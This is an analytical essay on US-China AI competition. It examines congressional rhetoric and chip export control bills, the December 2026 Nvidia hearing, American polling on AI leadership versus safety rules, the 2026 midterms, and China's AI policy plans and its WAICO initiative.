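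Congressional votes are better evidence of agreement between the parties than of outbidding. Linggong Kong examined 138 roll-call votes on China from 1989 to 2024, scoring separately how far the parties differed and how hawkish each was. On national security, both parties became more hawkish and the difference between them shrank, though they still disagreed on trade and cultural exchange. Kong interprets the convergence on national security as partly a response to an external threat. CSIS's *All Bark and No Bite?* likewise found that every China law enacted by the 2023–2024 Congress had bipartisan support.

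But a roll call doesn't show whether a member believes in a bill or is afraid to oppose it, and party leaders choose which bills get a vote. China Focus' *Speaking With One Voice?* (2021) looked at cosponsors instead, since leaders have less control over them, and found a more divided Congress. A resolution on Tibet had 17 Democratic and 16 Republican supporters, but a Democratic bill requiring intelligence agencies to tell Congress when someone in the executive branch had disclosed secrets to China had no Republican support, perhaps because Donald Trump was president.

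### Attacks on rivals as weak

Political scientists Jack Zhang, John Kuk and Deborah Seligsohn studied how members of Congress talked about China after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, when cheap imports led to layoffs in American factories. According to the University of Kansas' *Use of 'China bashing' rhetoric reveals partisan divide, study finds*, they analyzed lawmakers' press releases with a statistical method that sorts text by topic, and compared districts hit hard by the imports with other districts. Republicans in the hard-hit districts criticized China more but still supported freer trade. Democrats in similar districts did not become more critical.

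If this had been outbidding, the Democrats would have responded with tougher language of their own. Zhang argues that Republicans needed someone to blame for layoffs because they supported the trade policy that caused them. The tougher language was a substitute for tougher policy, at least at first, though Zhang thinks it later helped Trump's campaign against China succeed.

The South China Morning Post's *Washington's consensus on China rarely unites US lawmakers, research finds* describes a 2022 study that offers more direct evidence. It found that members of both parties regarded Beijing as a threat, but often used the subject to attack rivals for not being tough enough. The study called China "a potent tool in the Congressional repertoire". The newspaper's example was Tim Ryan, an Ohio Democrat who ran for the Senate that year with the message "It's us versus China". Some Democratic colleagues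 accused him of spreading fear. He won his primary with about 70 percent of the vote and lost the general election to JD Vance, but neither result shows how the message affected his vote.

Marandici (2023), in *A Second Cold War?*, collected transcripts of every televised presidential and vice-presidential debate from 1960 to 2020 and found 305 references to China. They peaked at 58 in 1960, 61 in 2012 and 96 in 2020, and there were none in 1996 or 2000, although China's economy was growing rapidly. Marandici concludes that candidates' electoral needs, as well as China's rise, determine how they talk about it. He finds that each party portrays the other as "weak on China", and he counted 19 references to an opponent's corrupt ties to the country.

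The debates contain something close to a bidding war over China's currency. In 2004 John Kerry attacked President Bush for failing to confront China over keeping its currency cheap. Barack Obama repeated the charge, and in 2012 Mitt Romney promised to declare China a currency manipulator and impose tariffs. But real trade disputes were also growing in those years, and the 2020 peak owed much to the pandemic. Marandici also notes that winners often retract what they promised, so a campaign bid may never become policy. In 1976 Jimmy Carter talked of defending Taiwan's freedom, but as president he ended the American defence treaty with the island.

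### The race frame in AI hearings

Senator Ted Cruz warned about China and AI long before the subject could win many votes. According to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, he opened a hearing in late 2016 by saying that ceding leadership to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" could have grave consequences for national security. He made much the same argument in May 2025, when he chaired a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where OpenAI's Sam Altman testified. This consistency suggests that Cruz believes the argument, though it also fits his long-standing preference for light regulation.

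Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, used the same language at the hearing. That month the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, warned that America would lose the race to China without it. Cruz championed the ban in the Senate, but Cantwell helped lead the opposition. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill, with Cruz joining the majority at the end. Such a lopsided vote suggests that fear of looking weak on China does not control how senators vote on AI.

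Roll Call found members of both parties using the race to argue for policies they already favoured. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, cited an "AI arms race" in support of a bill to waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican who wants more coal production, said that China's new coal plants had put America "on the precipice of losing the AI race". Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that politicians used the story of a race "to unlock" other policies, which deserve to be judged on their merits.

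These members were not outbidding one another, because more coal and quicker permits are not tougher or softer versions of the same policy. One Republican, Blake Moore of Utah, complained in January 2026 that the phrase about beating China had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies lay behind it. Politicians may also gain little from outbidding one another on AI. The pollster Dan Cassino told Roll Call that he had not seen candidates "running hard" on AI regulation and safety, and expected energy prices to matter more in the midterms. If he is right, the reward for toughness on AI may be closer to the illustration's 0.4 points than to its 3 points.

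### The fight over Nvidia's chips

Outbidding over AI is most likely in debates over advanced chip sales, where a politician can clearly be tougher or softer. In 2025 the Senate passed Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to remove a similar measure from that year's defence bill. The Trump administration then moved to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line.

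Democrats accused the Trump administration of weakness. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January 2026 that it was "ceding our advantages in the AI race" and using export controls as a bargaining chip in tariff talks. He had his own bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips. Republicans also objected, though more tactfully. Brian Mast, who chairs the committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act with six other Republicans in December 2025 (*H.R. 6875*, U.S. Congress, 2025). The committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) presented the bill as the kind of oversight Congress already had over arms sales.

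Congress has since considered several versions of this bill. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describe the first version. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) summarizes the Senate bill, and WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) gives the terms included in the Senate's defence bill. Faisal describes the latest version.

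| Version | Main terms |
|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | Ends existing licences and denies new ones until the administration submits a new security strategy; afterwards gives Congress 30 days to review sales of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's H20 |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Bans the most capable chips; requires certifications and 30 days' notice to Congress before licences for other advanced chips; speeds up exports to allies |
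| Senate defence bill, July 2026 | Extends the existing ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months; requires individual licences and certifications for weaker ones; orders a government strategy for AI "victory" over China |
| Terms for the final defence bill, December 2026 | Bans Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months; restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad; gives Congress 30 days to block other licences |

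The demands did not rise steadily, and the changes look more like ordinary bargaining than a contest in which every new bid has to exceed the last. The later terms omit the House version's blanket denial but add a restriction on remote use, aimed at companies that had found a way around the earlier rules. In May the sponsors described a ban that would keep the most capable chips from adversaries "under any circumstances" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), but by July the proposed ban lasted 18 months. Legislators also softened a companion measure, the MATCH Act, so that foreign companies such as the Dutch firm ASML could service restricted chip-making tools in China with American permission.

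The language became more warlike even when the bills' terms did not. Mast said that the House bill kept chips from "Chinese commie spies", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances AI OVERWATCH Act*, and the July version called for an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". A politician can easily sound tougher than a rival by using an aggressive title and leaving the details to the negotiators.

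A ban is a tougher demand than the GAIN AI Act, which only put American buyers first. But the change came after the administration's decision on the H200, so members of Congress may have been reacting to a policy they considered dangerous. The ban would also largely write into law Trump's existing prohibition on exporting the most advanced chips, and its main effect would be to stop him from reversing it.

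Support for the Senate bill points to agreement between the parties. Its leading sponsors were Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat, and each party supplied three of the first six sponsors. But the parties still competed in how they explained the bill, and members could vote for the same restrictions while giving voters different reasons. Banks said he wanted to "reinforce President Trump's policy", whereas Warren accused the administration of selling out.

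Republicans who went further than Trump also risked criticism. Lawfare reports that the White House AI adviser criticized the House bill and conservative influencers attacked it. In Rabushka and Shepsle's account, attacks come from politicians who demand more. Here some of the pressure came from people who favored a softer line, because Republicans valued loyalty to the president as well as toughness on China.

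### The December 2026 hearing

In autumn 2026, it became public that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. The Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that lawmakers and advocates told Reuters the news made new limits on chips more likely. Huang later testified that he had never given her sensitive information and had not believed she was an intelligence asset.

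Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that legislators had moved in July to include all three chip measures in the defence bill, so the scandal cannot explain why they were there. It may help explain why Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, came to support them. Scott had held that June's hearing on American dominance in AI, but Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that he signalled support for the bills "for the first time" on 3 December, the day Huang was to testify. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed.

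Scott then opened the hearing by framing the AI race as a matter of national survival. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), he said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing was "not an option". He added that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". He criticized Nvidia but did not mention Trump in his opening statement. Warren attacked both Nvidia and Trump, saying that Huang's "friends in the Trump administration" stood to make a lot of money from selling out.

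Scott was moving toward a position that Warren already held, as the softer candidate does in the illustration. But he stopped once he had caught up, and he told the audience that anyone looking for bipartisanship had found it. He also had new information to respond to, because Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Scott's timing doesn't show whether he sincerely cared about export controls or feared being the last defender of a company in disgrace, since either motive would have given a senator reason to tighten the controls that week.

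Warren's speech also shows that a politician can be tough on China without wanting America to build AI faster. She said Congress needed "to rein in unlimited development" of AI, and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. She also argued that whatever Americans thought of AI regulation, none of them wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. Politicians could therefore keep outbidding each other on chips even if the public turned against the race.

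As of 4 December 2026, the chip measures had not become law. If they pass as part of the defence act, the vote will be weak evidence of support for them, because members could not vote against them without rejecting the whole defence budget.

### What moderation costs

Outbidding works only if politicians who refuse to join in are punished for it. Chivvis and Miller found fear among moderates, which is evidence that members expect punishment, but members who have actually been punished are harder to find. Five senators voted against the Taiwan Policy Act in committee in 2022. Three of them, Brian Schatz, Chris Van Hollen and Rand Paul, faced voters that November and kept their seats. All three represented states that their parties usually win, so dissent carried less electoral risk for them.

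Opponents attacked Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont after he held a panel with Chinese scientists at the Capitol in April 2026 to argue for cooperation on the dangers of AI.

Sanders persisted, and in September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law, and in November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek reported that in early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and again asked for a pause.

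Sanders kept raising the subject after April, which suggests he did not fear looking weak, but he is unusually well protected. He has won Vermont comfortably for years, and his vote against giving China normal trade status under President Clinton makes it harder to call him soft. Members in close races have neither advantage. If the attacks on Sanders had an effect, it would be on these members, who may have decided not to invite Chinese scientists to events.

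## What the American public thinks and whether race language moves it

Politicians who fear looking soft on China are guessing how voters would react, and surveys can help test that guess. In AI, mass hostility in Kaufman's sense would mean broad support for keeping China behind even when Americans have to give something up. Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, and most would like to slow China down. But when pollsters mention a specific tradeoff, such as weaker safety rules, most people reject it.

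### A rival more than an enemy

In July 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which polls Americans on foreign policy every year, asked whether the United States should pursue friendly cooperation with China or actively limit its power. Zhou (2025), in *US public sees China in more positive light*, reports that 53 percent chose cooperation and 44 percent chose limits. Zhou's newspaper, China Daily, belongs to the Chinese state and had reason to publicize the figures, but the Council conducted the survey. Democrats and independents had moved toward engagement, while Republicans still wanted to limit China's rise. The Council's *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* reports that 59 percent of Generation Z favored engagement, up from 38 percent a year earlier.

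Americans can want engagement with China without trusting Beijing. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people by American Compass, a conservative think tank, 70 percent believed that the Communist Party controls both China's companies and its army, so anything that helps one can help the other. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) describes a poll in which Americans largely saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance, yet wanted strong trade with it and lower tariffs. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) found that voters regard China as "a competitor to be beaten, not an enemy to be vanquished". A competitor is neither the enemy nor the inferior that Kaufman's theory requires.

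### Wanting to lead, but not at any price

Surveys on AI itself seem to disagree about how much Americans care about the race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked whether the public shared the White House's view that America must win, and reported "a resounding yes". In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), fewer than half of 3,488 adults called American leadership extremely or very important. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that most of the difference comes from the questions.

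Two other surveys asked people to weigh speed against safety. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report on a 2025 Gallup poll conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt funds. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research.

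| Survey | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is it that the United States lead the world in AI, from 0 to 10? | 37% chose 10; 72% chose 6 or more |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Is it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries? | 79% yes |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 22% extremely, 21% very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
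| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules; 9% go as fast as possible |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if that means potentially ceding the lead to China? | A majority for stricter rules |

Pew's result is 43 percent or 77 percent depending on whether "somewhat important" counts as a yes, and the second figure is close to Gallup's. The three questions about leadership mention no tradeoff, so they are easy to agree with. When a question does mention one, the majority for racing disappears, even in a poll whose sponsor has long argued that America must stay ahead. In Swartz's survey, more Republicans wanted stricter rules than opposed them, even if America's lead was at risk.

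Pollsters can also tilt a question the other way. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stronger rules, found that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. Hardly anyone in Congress proposes no regulation at all. In the same survey, voters' support for banning data centres from their area also depended on the alternative offered. It was 57 percent when the other choice was a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38 percent when the other choice was one with safety rules.

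Americans are more willing to hold China back than to loosen their own rules. A Change Research survey from March 2025 found majority support across party lines for slowing China's AI development. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats backed export controls on AI going to adversaries. These results are the best evidence of public support for dominance, though a voter could favor such limits simply to keep chips out of Chinese weapons. Gallup found that support for American AI weapons depended on other countries building them first. That is how people behave in an ordinary security dilemma, whereas in Kaufman's version they would be expected to support the weapons whatever China did.

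The RAND survey gives some support to Kaufman's later idea of symbolic predispositions. People who said they were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership in it but were no more worried than others about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that the worry comes from broader attitudes to China and has little to do with AI. The inference is tentative because it relies on people's ratings of their own familiarity.

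Worry about China was also linked to whom people would trust to run advanced AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analyzed the same 2,000 responses. "None of the above" was the most popular answer, but among people who did choose an institution, more than half picked either a partnership of several countries or one between government and business. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership, on a scale from 0 to 10, went with about 14 percent higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", but concern had no clear link to support for a multinational body.

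Focus groups held in July and August 2026 suggest something similar. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated its own AI, and that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Engagious was looking for messages that would win support for safety rules, and a few focus groups cannot represent the country. But the men's reasoning is sensible, because someone who thinks one-sided restraint is dangerous has a reason to want a treaty. The obstacle is distrust of the Chinese Communist Party. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 74 percent did not trust the party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

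### Officials are more alarmed than the public

For *The Elusive Consensus* (2026), Lin and Ralston surveyed 1,931 members of the public and 1,270 foreign policy experts in December 2022 to compare their views. The experts were academics, think tank researchers, and policymakers who had served under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump in his first term. The survey was about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad, and had no questions about AI.

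Respondents rated the initiative's threat to American interests from 0 to 6. Policymakers rated it 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than the other groups, whose averages were close to neutral. Republicans rated the threat higher than Democrats in every group, by 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 among policymakers. Think tank researchers who called themselves security experts rated it about half a point higher than their colleagues did. East Asia experts rated it 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than other respondents.

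Lin and Ralston also tested whether China could say anything to reassure Americans. Everyone read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called concerns about the initiative in Africa overstated. One randomly chosen group read nothing more, and each of the others read one further reason:

- China was waiving and restructuring African countries' debts, which costs it money.
- Africa would gain from the initiative, and so would the United States if it took part.
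- America invests in Africa too, so it was only fair to let China do the same.

The promise of debt relief lowered the threat rating by 0.50 points among think tank researchers. The appeal to mutual gain lowered it by about 0.53 points among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts, who otherwise disagree about China. None of the messages reassured policymakers, and the appeal to fairness raised the threat rating by about 0.23 points among both policymakers and the public. Lin and Ralston suggest that Americans who do not see China as an equal may hear a request for fairness as a challenge to American primacy.

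That reading fits the belief in primacy common in American talk of AI, but 0.23 points on a seven-point scale is a small effect. With three messages and so many subgroups, a few differences will appear by chance. The public may have been neutral because few people had heard much about the Belt and Road. Lin and Ralston do not say that the policymakers are wrong, and policymakers may know things that the public does not. The reassurance also might not carry over to AI, because outsiders can see a cancelled debt more easily than a cancelled training run.

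The gap between officials and the public still matters for Kaufman's theory, because in the mass-led wars he describes, crowds pushed reluctant officials toward a fight. If Lin and Ralston's result holds for AI, officials are more frightened than the public.

### Experiments on race language

Few experiments have tested whether talk of an AI race changes what Americans want. The closest is Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. All of them read that leading analysts believed a US-China AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short news article (Center for the Governance of AI, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*). One version quoted a National Security Council official on the need to invest heavily and stay ahead of China, another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and a third quoted Stephen Hawking on using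 AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then judged two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsened the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both. The call to stay ahead had no detectable effect on either answer. Only the Musk article had a detectable effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent.

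The experiment is weaker evidence against the race frame's influence than it appears, because even the comparison group had read that a race was under way. It tested what a further nationalist message adds, which was very little. Measuring the effect of the frame itself would require some respondents to read about AI without any mention of a race. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and reading one news article is a poor test of the effect of years of repetition.

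America's New Majority Project found a larger effect with a weaker method. It asked people how fast America should develop AI, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. The share who wanted AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, so two-thirds still did not choose maximum speed. The poll had no comparison group, and people asked the same question twice with a warning in between can easily guess which answer the pollster wants.

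In a pilot reported in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict the use of a technology, and varied who owned it. Foreign ownership lowered support by 0.58 points, about half a standard deviation. Average support was lower for a competitor's technology than for a friendly country's, but their statistical model gave the opposite result, so the pilot cannot show whether the drop reflects rivalry with China or a general preference for American products.

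*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports the clearest effect. Reminders of the AI competition or of American sanctions made Chinese internet users more willing to share personal data with private companies. The effect was concentrated among men and university graduates, and the study attributes it to nationalism. Giving up some privacy to help one's country compete is the kind of sacrifice Kaufman's theory predicts. No comparable experiment on Americans seems to exist.

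### The 2026 midterms

Elections, unlike polls, test whether a message is worth a candidate's time and money. On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, for many reasons that had nothing to do with AI or China. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on domestic concerns about AI: job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres.

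Some candidates' supporters did use China in their advertising. Before the Texas primary in March, a fund linked to Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, ran an advertisement for the Republican Chris Gober. According to The Texas Tribune, it never explicitly mentioned AI, only Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China". The industry's strategists apparently thought that beating China would appeal to Republican primary voters more than AI would.

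Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well. The safety side also had money, and by June funds affiliated with Public First had spent $16.6 million on congressional races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). But Transformer also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's losses are therefore weak evidence of how voters respond to the China argument, especially because many of its advertisements did not mention AI.

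In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, published before the campaign, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans about candidates, randomly varying each candidate's party and position on AI. Both parties' voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed them. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against such limits. Their experiment did not mention China, so it does not show whether an appeal to the race would have won support for the unpopular positions.

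Local votes on data centres come closest to testing whether Americans will accept the burdens of the race, since more powerful AI cannot be built without data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states to restrict construction, and Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* that voters sided against the industry almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The race was not a strong enough reason for most of these voters to accept a data centre nearby, but the results do not amount to a rejection of the race, since voters may still want America to win with data centres built elsewhere.

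Opposition to data centres had been growing quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 49 percent of adults opposed new ones in their area in February and March, and 61 percent in June and July. Among Republicans, the figure rose from 39 to 54 percent. Promoters of the AI race noticed the public mood. In a Washington Times opinion article, Lilla Nora Kiss described students at the University of Arizona jeering Eric Schmidt when he spoke about AI, and warned that American hesitation was "a strategic advantage for China".

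### Do politicians follow the public, lead it or misread it?

Majorities in both parties support export controls on chips, so senators who compete to tighten them are following their voters, or at least not defying them. Within AI policy, public support for these controls comes closest to the mass hostility in Kaufman's theory. It would be stronger evidence for the theory if voters still supported the controls after hearing what they cost American companies.

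There is little sign that leaders have created hostility toward China. Americans' feelings toward the country warmed by 11 points on a 100-point scale between August 2024 and July 2025, while officials in Washington talked increasingly about a race. Race language may have shaped other beliefs, such as which country is ahead in AI. Pew found that 36 percent of Americans think China is ahead and only 12 percent think the United States is, although America leads in computing power and, by a smaller margin, in models. But in 2018, before most of the campaign to promote the race, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents already rated China higher, with 52 percent calling its AI research above average or best in the world and 46 percent saying the same of America's.

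Politicians are most likely to misread voters when they assume that voters will give up safety rules to beat China. Voters say they won't, and the Senate's 99–1 vote to drop the ban on state AI laws suggests that most senators knew this by July 2025. It is harder to judge whether politicians are right to fear seeming soft on China. Stephanie Murphy, then a Democratic congresswoman from Florida, said in 2022 that "no politician, Republican or Democrat, can be seen as soft on China" (quoted in Heer 2025, *Washington's Dangerous China Consensus*). She may have been right then, and a Republican facing a primary may be right to think so now, but a Democrat who still believes it is probably out of date. However, the polls measure what voters prefer. Politicians also need to know what voters would punish, and none of these surveys measured that for China and AI together.

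If leaders are mostly following the public on chips and misjudging it on safety, neither of Kaufman's routes to escalation describes the American side well. The public is not pushing a reluctant government into the race, and the government has not persuaded the public to pay for one. The 2001 and 2006 versions of the theory require mass hostility, so they fit this case poorly. The 2019 version fits better because it can start from aggressive leaders, but it would have to explain why American officials fear China more than voters do.

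## Myths, fears and ambitions in Chinese AI policy

In the 2006 version of Kaufman's theory, hostile myths and fear for the group's survival have to be strong on both sides. Chinese leaders can draw on a national story that foreigners with better weapons humiliated a great civilization and that science will make it strong again. This story helps explain why China wants an AI industry that nobody else can cut off, but it is less clear that the story requires China to beat the United States.

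### Humiliation, rejuvenation and self-reliance

In China's official account, the century of humiliation began with the First Opium War against Britain in 1839 and ended with the Communist victory in 1949. Foreign powers repeatedly defeated China and took ports and territory, and Japan later occupied much of the country. Myths in Kaufman's sense can include accounts of real events such as these.

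*Shooting the Suns*, an Ideas Letter essay by Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School, describes the lesson the reformer Kang Youwei drew from watching foreign powers carve up the Qing empire in the late nineteenth century. Other intellectuals blamed Chinese culture, but Kang argued that Europe's strength had "nothing to do with philosophy" and came from material power, so China should send students abroad to learn about industry and navies. Mao Zedong promised in 1957 to overtake Britain and catch up with the United States, and after 1978 Deng Xiaoping made science and technology the engine of his reforms.

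Kaufman prefers history texts to speeches as evidence, and Chinese schoolbooks contain the same story. The political scientist Zheng Wang showed in *Never Forget National Humiliation* (2012) how the party changed history teaching after the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Lessons shifted from class struggle and Communist victories to what foreigners had done to China. The myth is therefore much older than the AI boom, and most Chinese people under 45 learned it at school. But its main villains are Japan and the European empires, so a speaker who wants to use it against the United States has to cast America in their role, much as American speakers cast China in the Soviet Union's.

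National rejuvenation is the promised outcome in China's AI policy narrative. Xi Jinping made the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" his theme in November 2012, within weeks of becoming party leader, and it is a stated aim of both the 2017 AI plan and the 2026 Five-Year Plan. The phrase is vague enough to cover both a China that nobody can bully and one that leads the world.

China's call for self-reliance comes from its experience of being cut off by foreign suppliers. The Soviet Union withdrew its engineers in 1960, and in April 2018 the United States barred the telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts. The next month Xi told an assembly of scientists that core technologies could not be "asked for, bought or begged for". Chinese officers drew the same lesson from the 1991 Gulf War as Aschenbrenner did. Bequelin quotes a military expert who recalled that the army found it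 "was decades behind the Americans".

### The 2017 plan and its 2030 goal

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Its first paragraph set the goal of building a "first-mover advantage", and the plan later called AI "a new focus of international competition". But DigiChina's full translation, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), does not mention the United States or AGI. The competitors it describes are the developed countries as a group. The planners admitted that China trailed these countries in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips, and set targets in three steps.

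| Year | Position China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

The yuan figures are goals for the size of the industry and do not commit the government to any spending. The State Council told agencies to use existing funds and attract private capital. Much of the plan covers everyday uses, such as farming, hospitals, courts and elder care. In one section, the planners asked for AI in military command, war-gaming and equipment. They also hoped that AI would help keep society stable by letting officials "grasp group cognition and psychological changes".

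The State Council's goal of making China the world's primary AI centre by 2030 is a claim to rank, since only one country can hold that position, and it resembles the American belief in primacy. But the State Council never described what would happen to China if it came second, so the plan contains only half of a fear narrative.

### The AI+ Initiative of 2025

Eight years later the emphasis had moved from leading in AI to using it. In August 2025 the State Council issued the AI+ Initiative, which CSET translated as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). The State Council told every ministry and province to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It also set adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It did not explain how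 to measure adoption, and its examples of smart devices include phones and cars, so the targets may be easier to meet than they sound.

The initiative contains no sums of money and no reference to the United States, rivalry or AGI. It supports better AI chips and very large computing clusters, which companies would need both for the most advanced models and for widespread use of AI.

### An appeal to other countries

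The Chinese government had addressed a foreign audience a month earlier, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The English version of the conference's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity" and treats its risks as a matter for global solidarity. Premier Li Qiang warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

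Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026 (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Caixin's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. Eight more countries soon joined, but WAICO had not settled its leadership by August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). WAICO is outside the United Nations, although the State Council had promised in the AI+ text to support the UN as the main channel for governing AI. The day after the signing, China's planning agency and other departments published a further action plan, with measures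 on data, computing power and open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

When Li used the word "monopoly", he implied that someone was to blame but did not say who. Beijing has described American controls on chips and model weights as attempts to maintain technological hegemony, according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026). Chinese diplomats thus present their country as the leader of those whom the United States shuts out, which may win it votes and customers abroad. The State Council also uses this cooperative language at home. It called AI an international public good in the AI+ text, which was an order to its own ministries and provinces. This is modest evidence of sincerity, since repeating a phrase at home is easy.

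### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes it as a framework that informs the country's other economic, industrial, technology and trade policies. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that it is the first such plan since the United States restricted exports of advanced chips.

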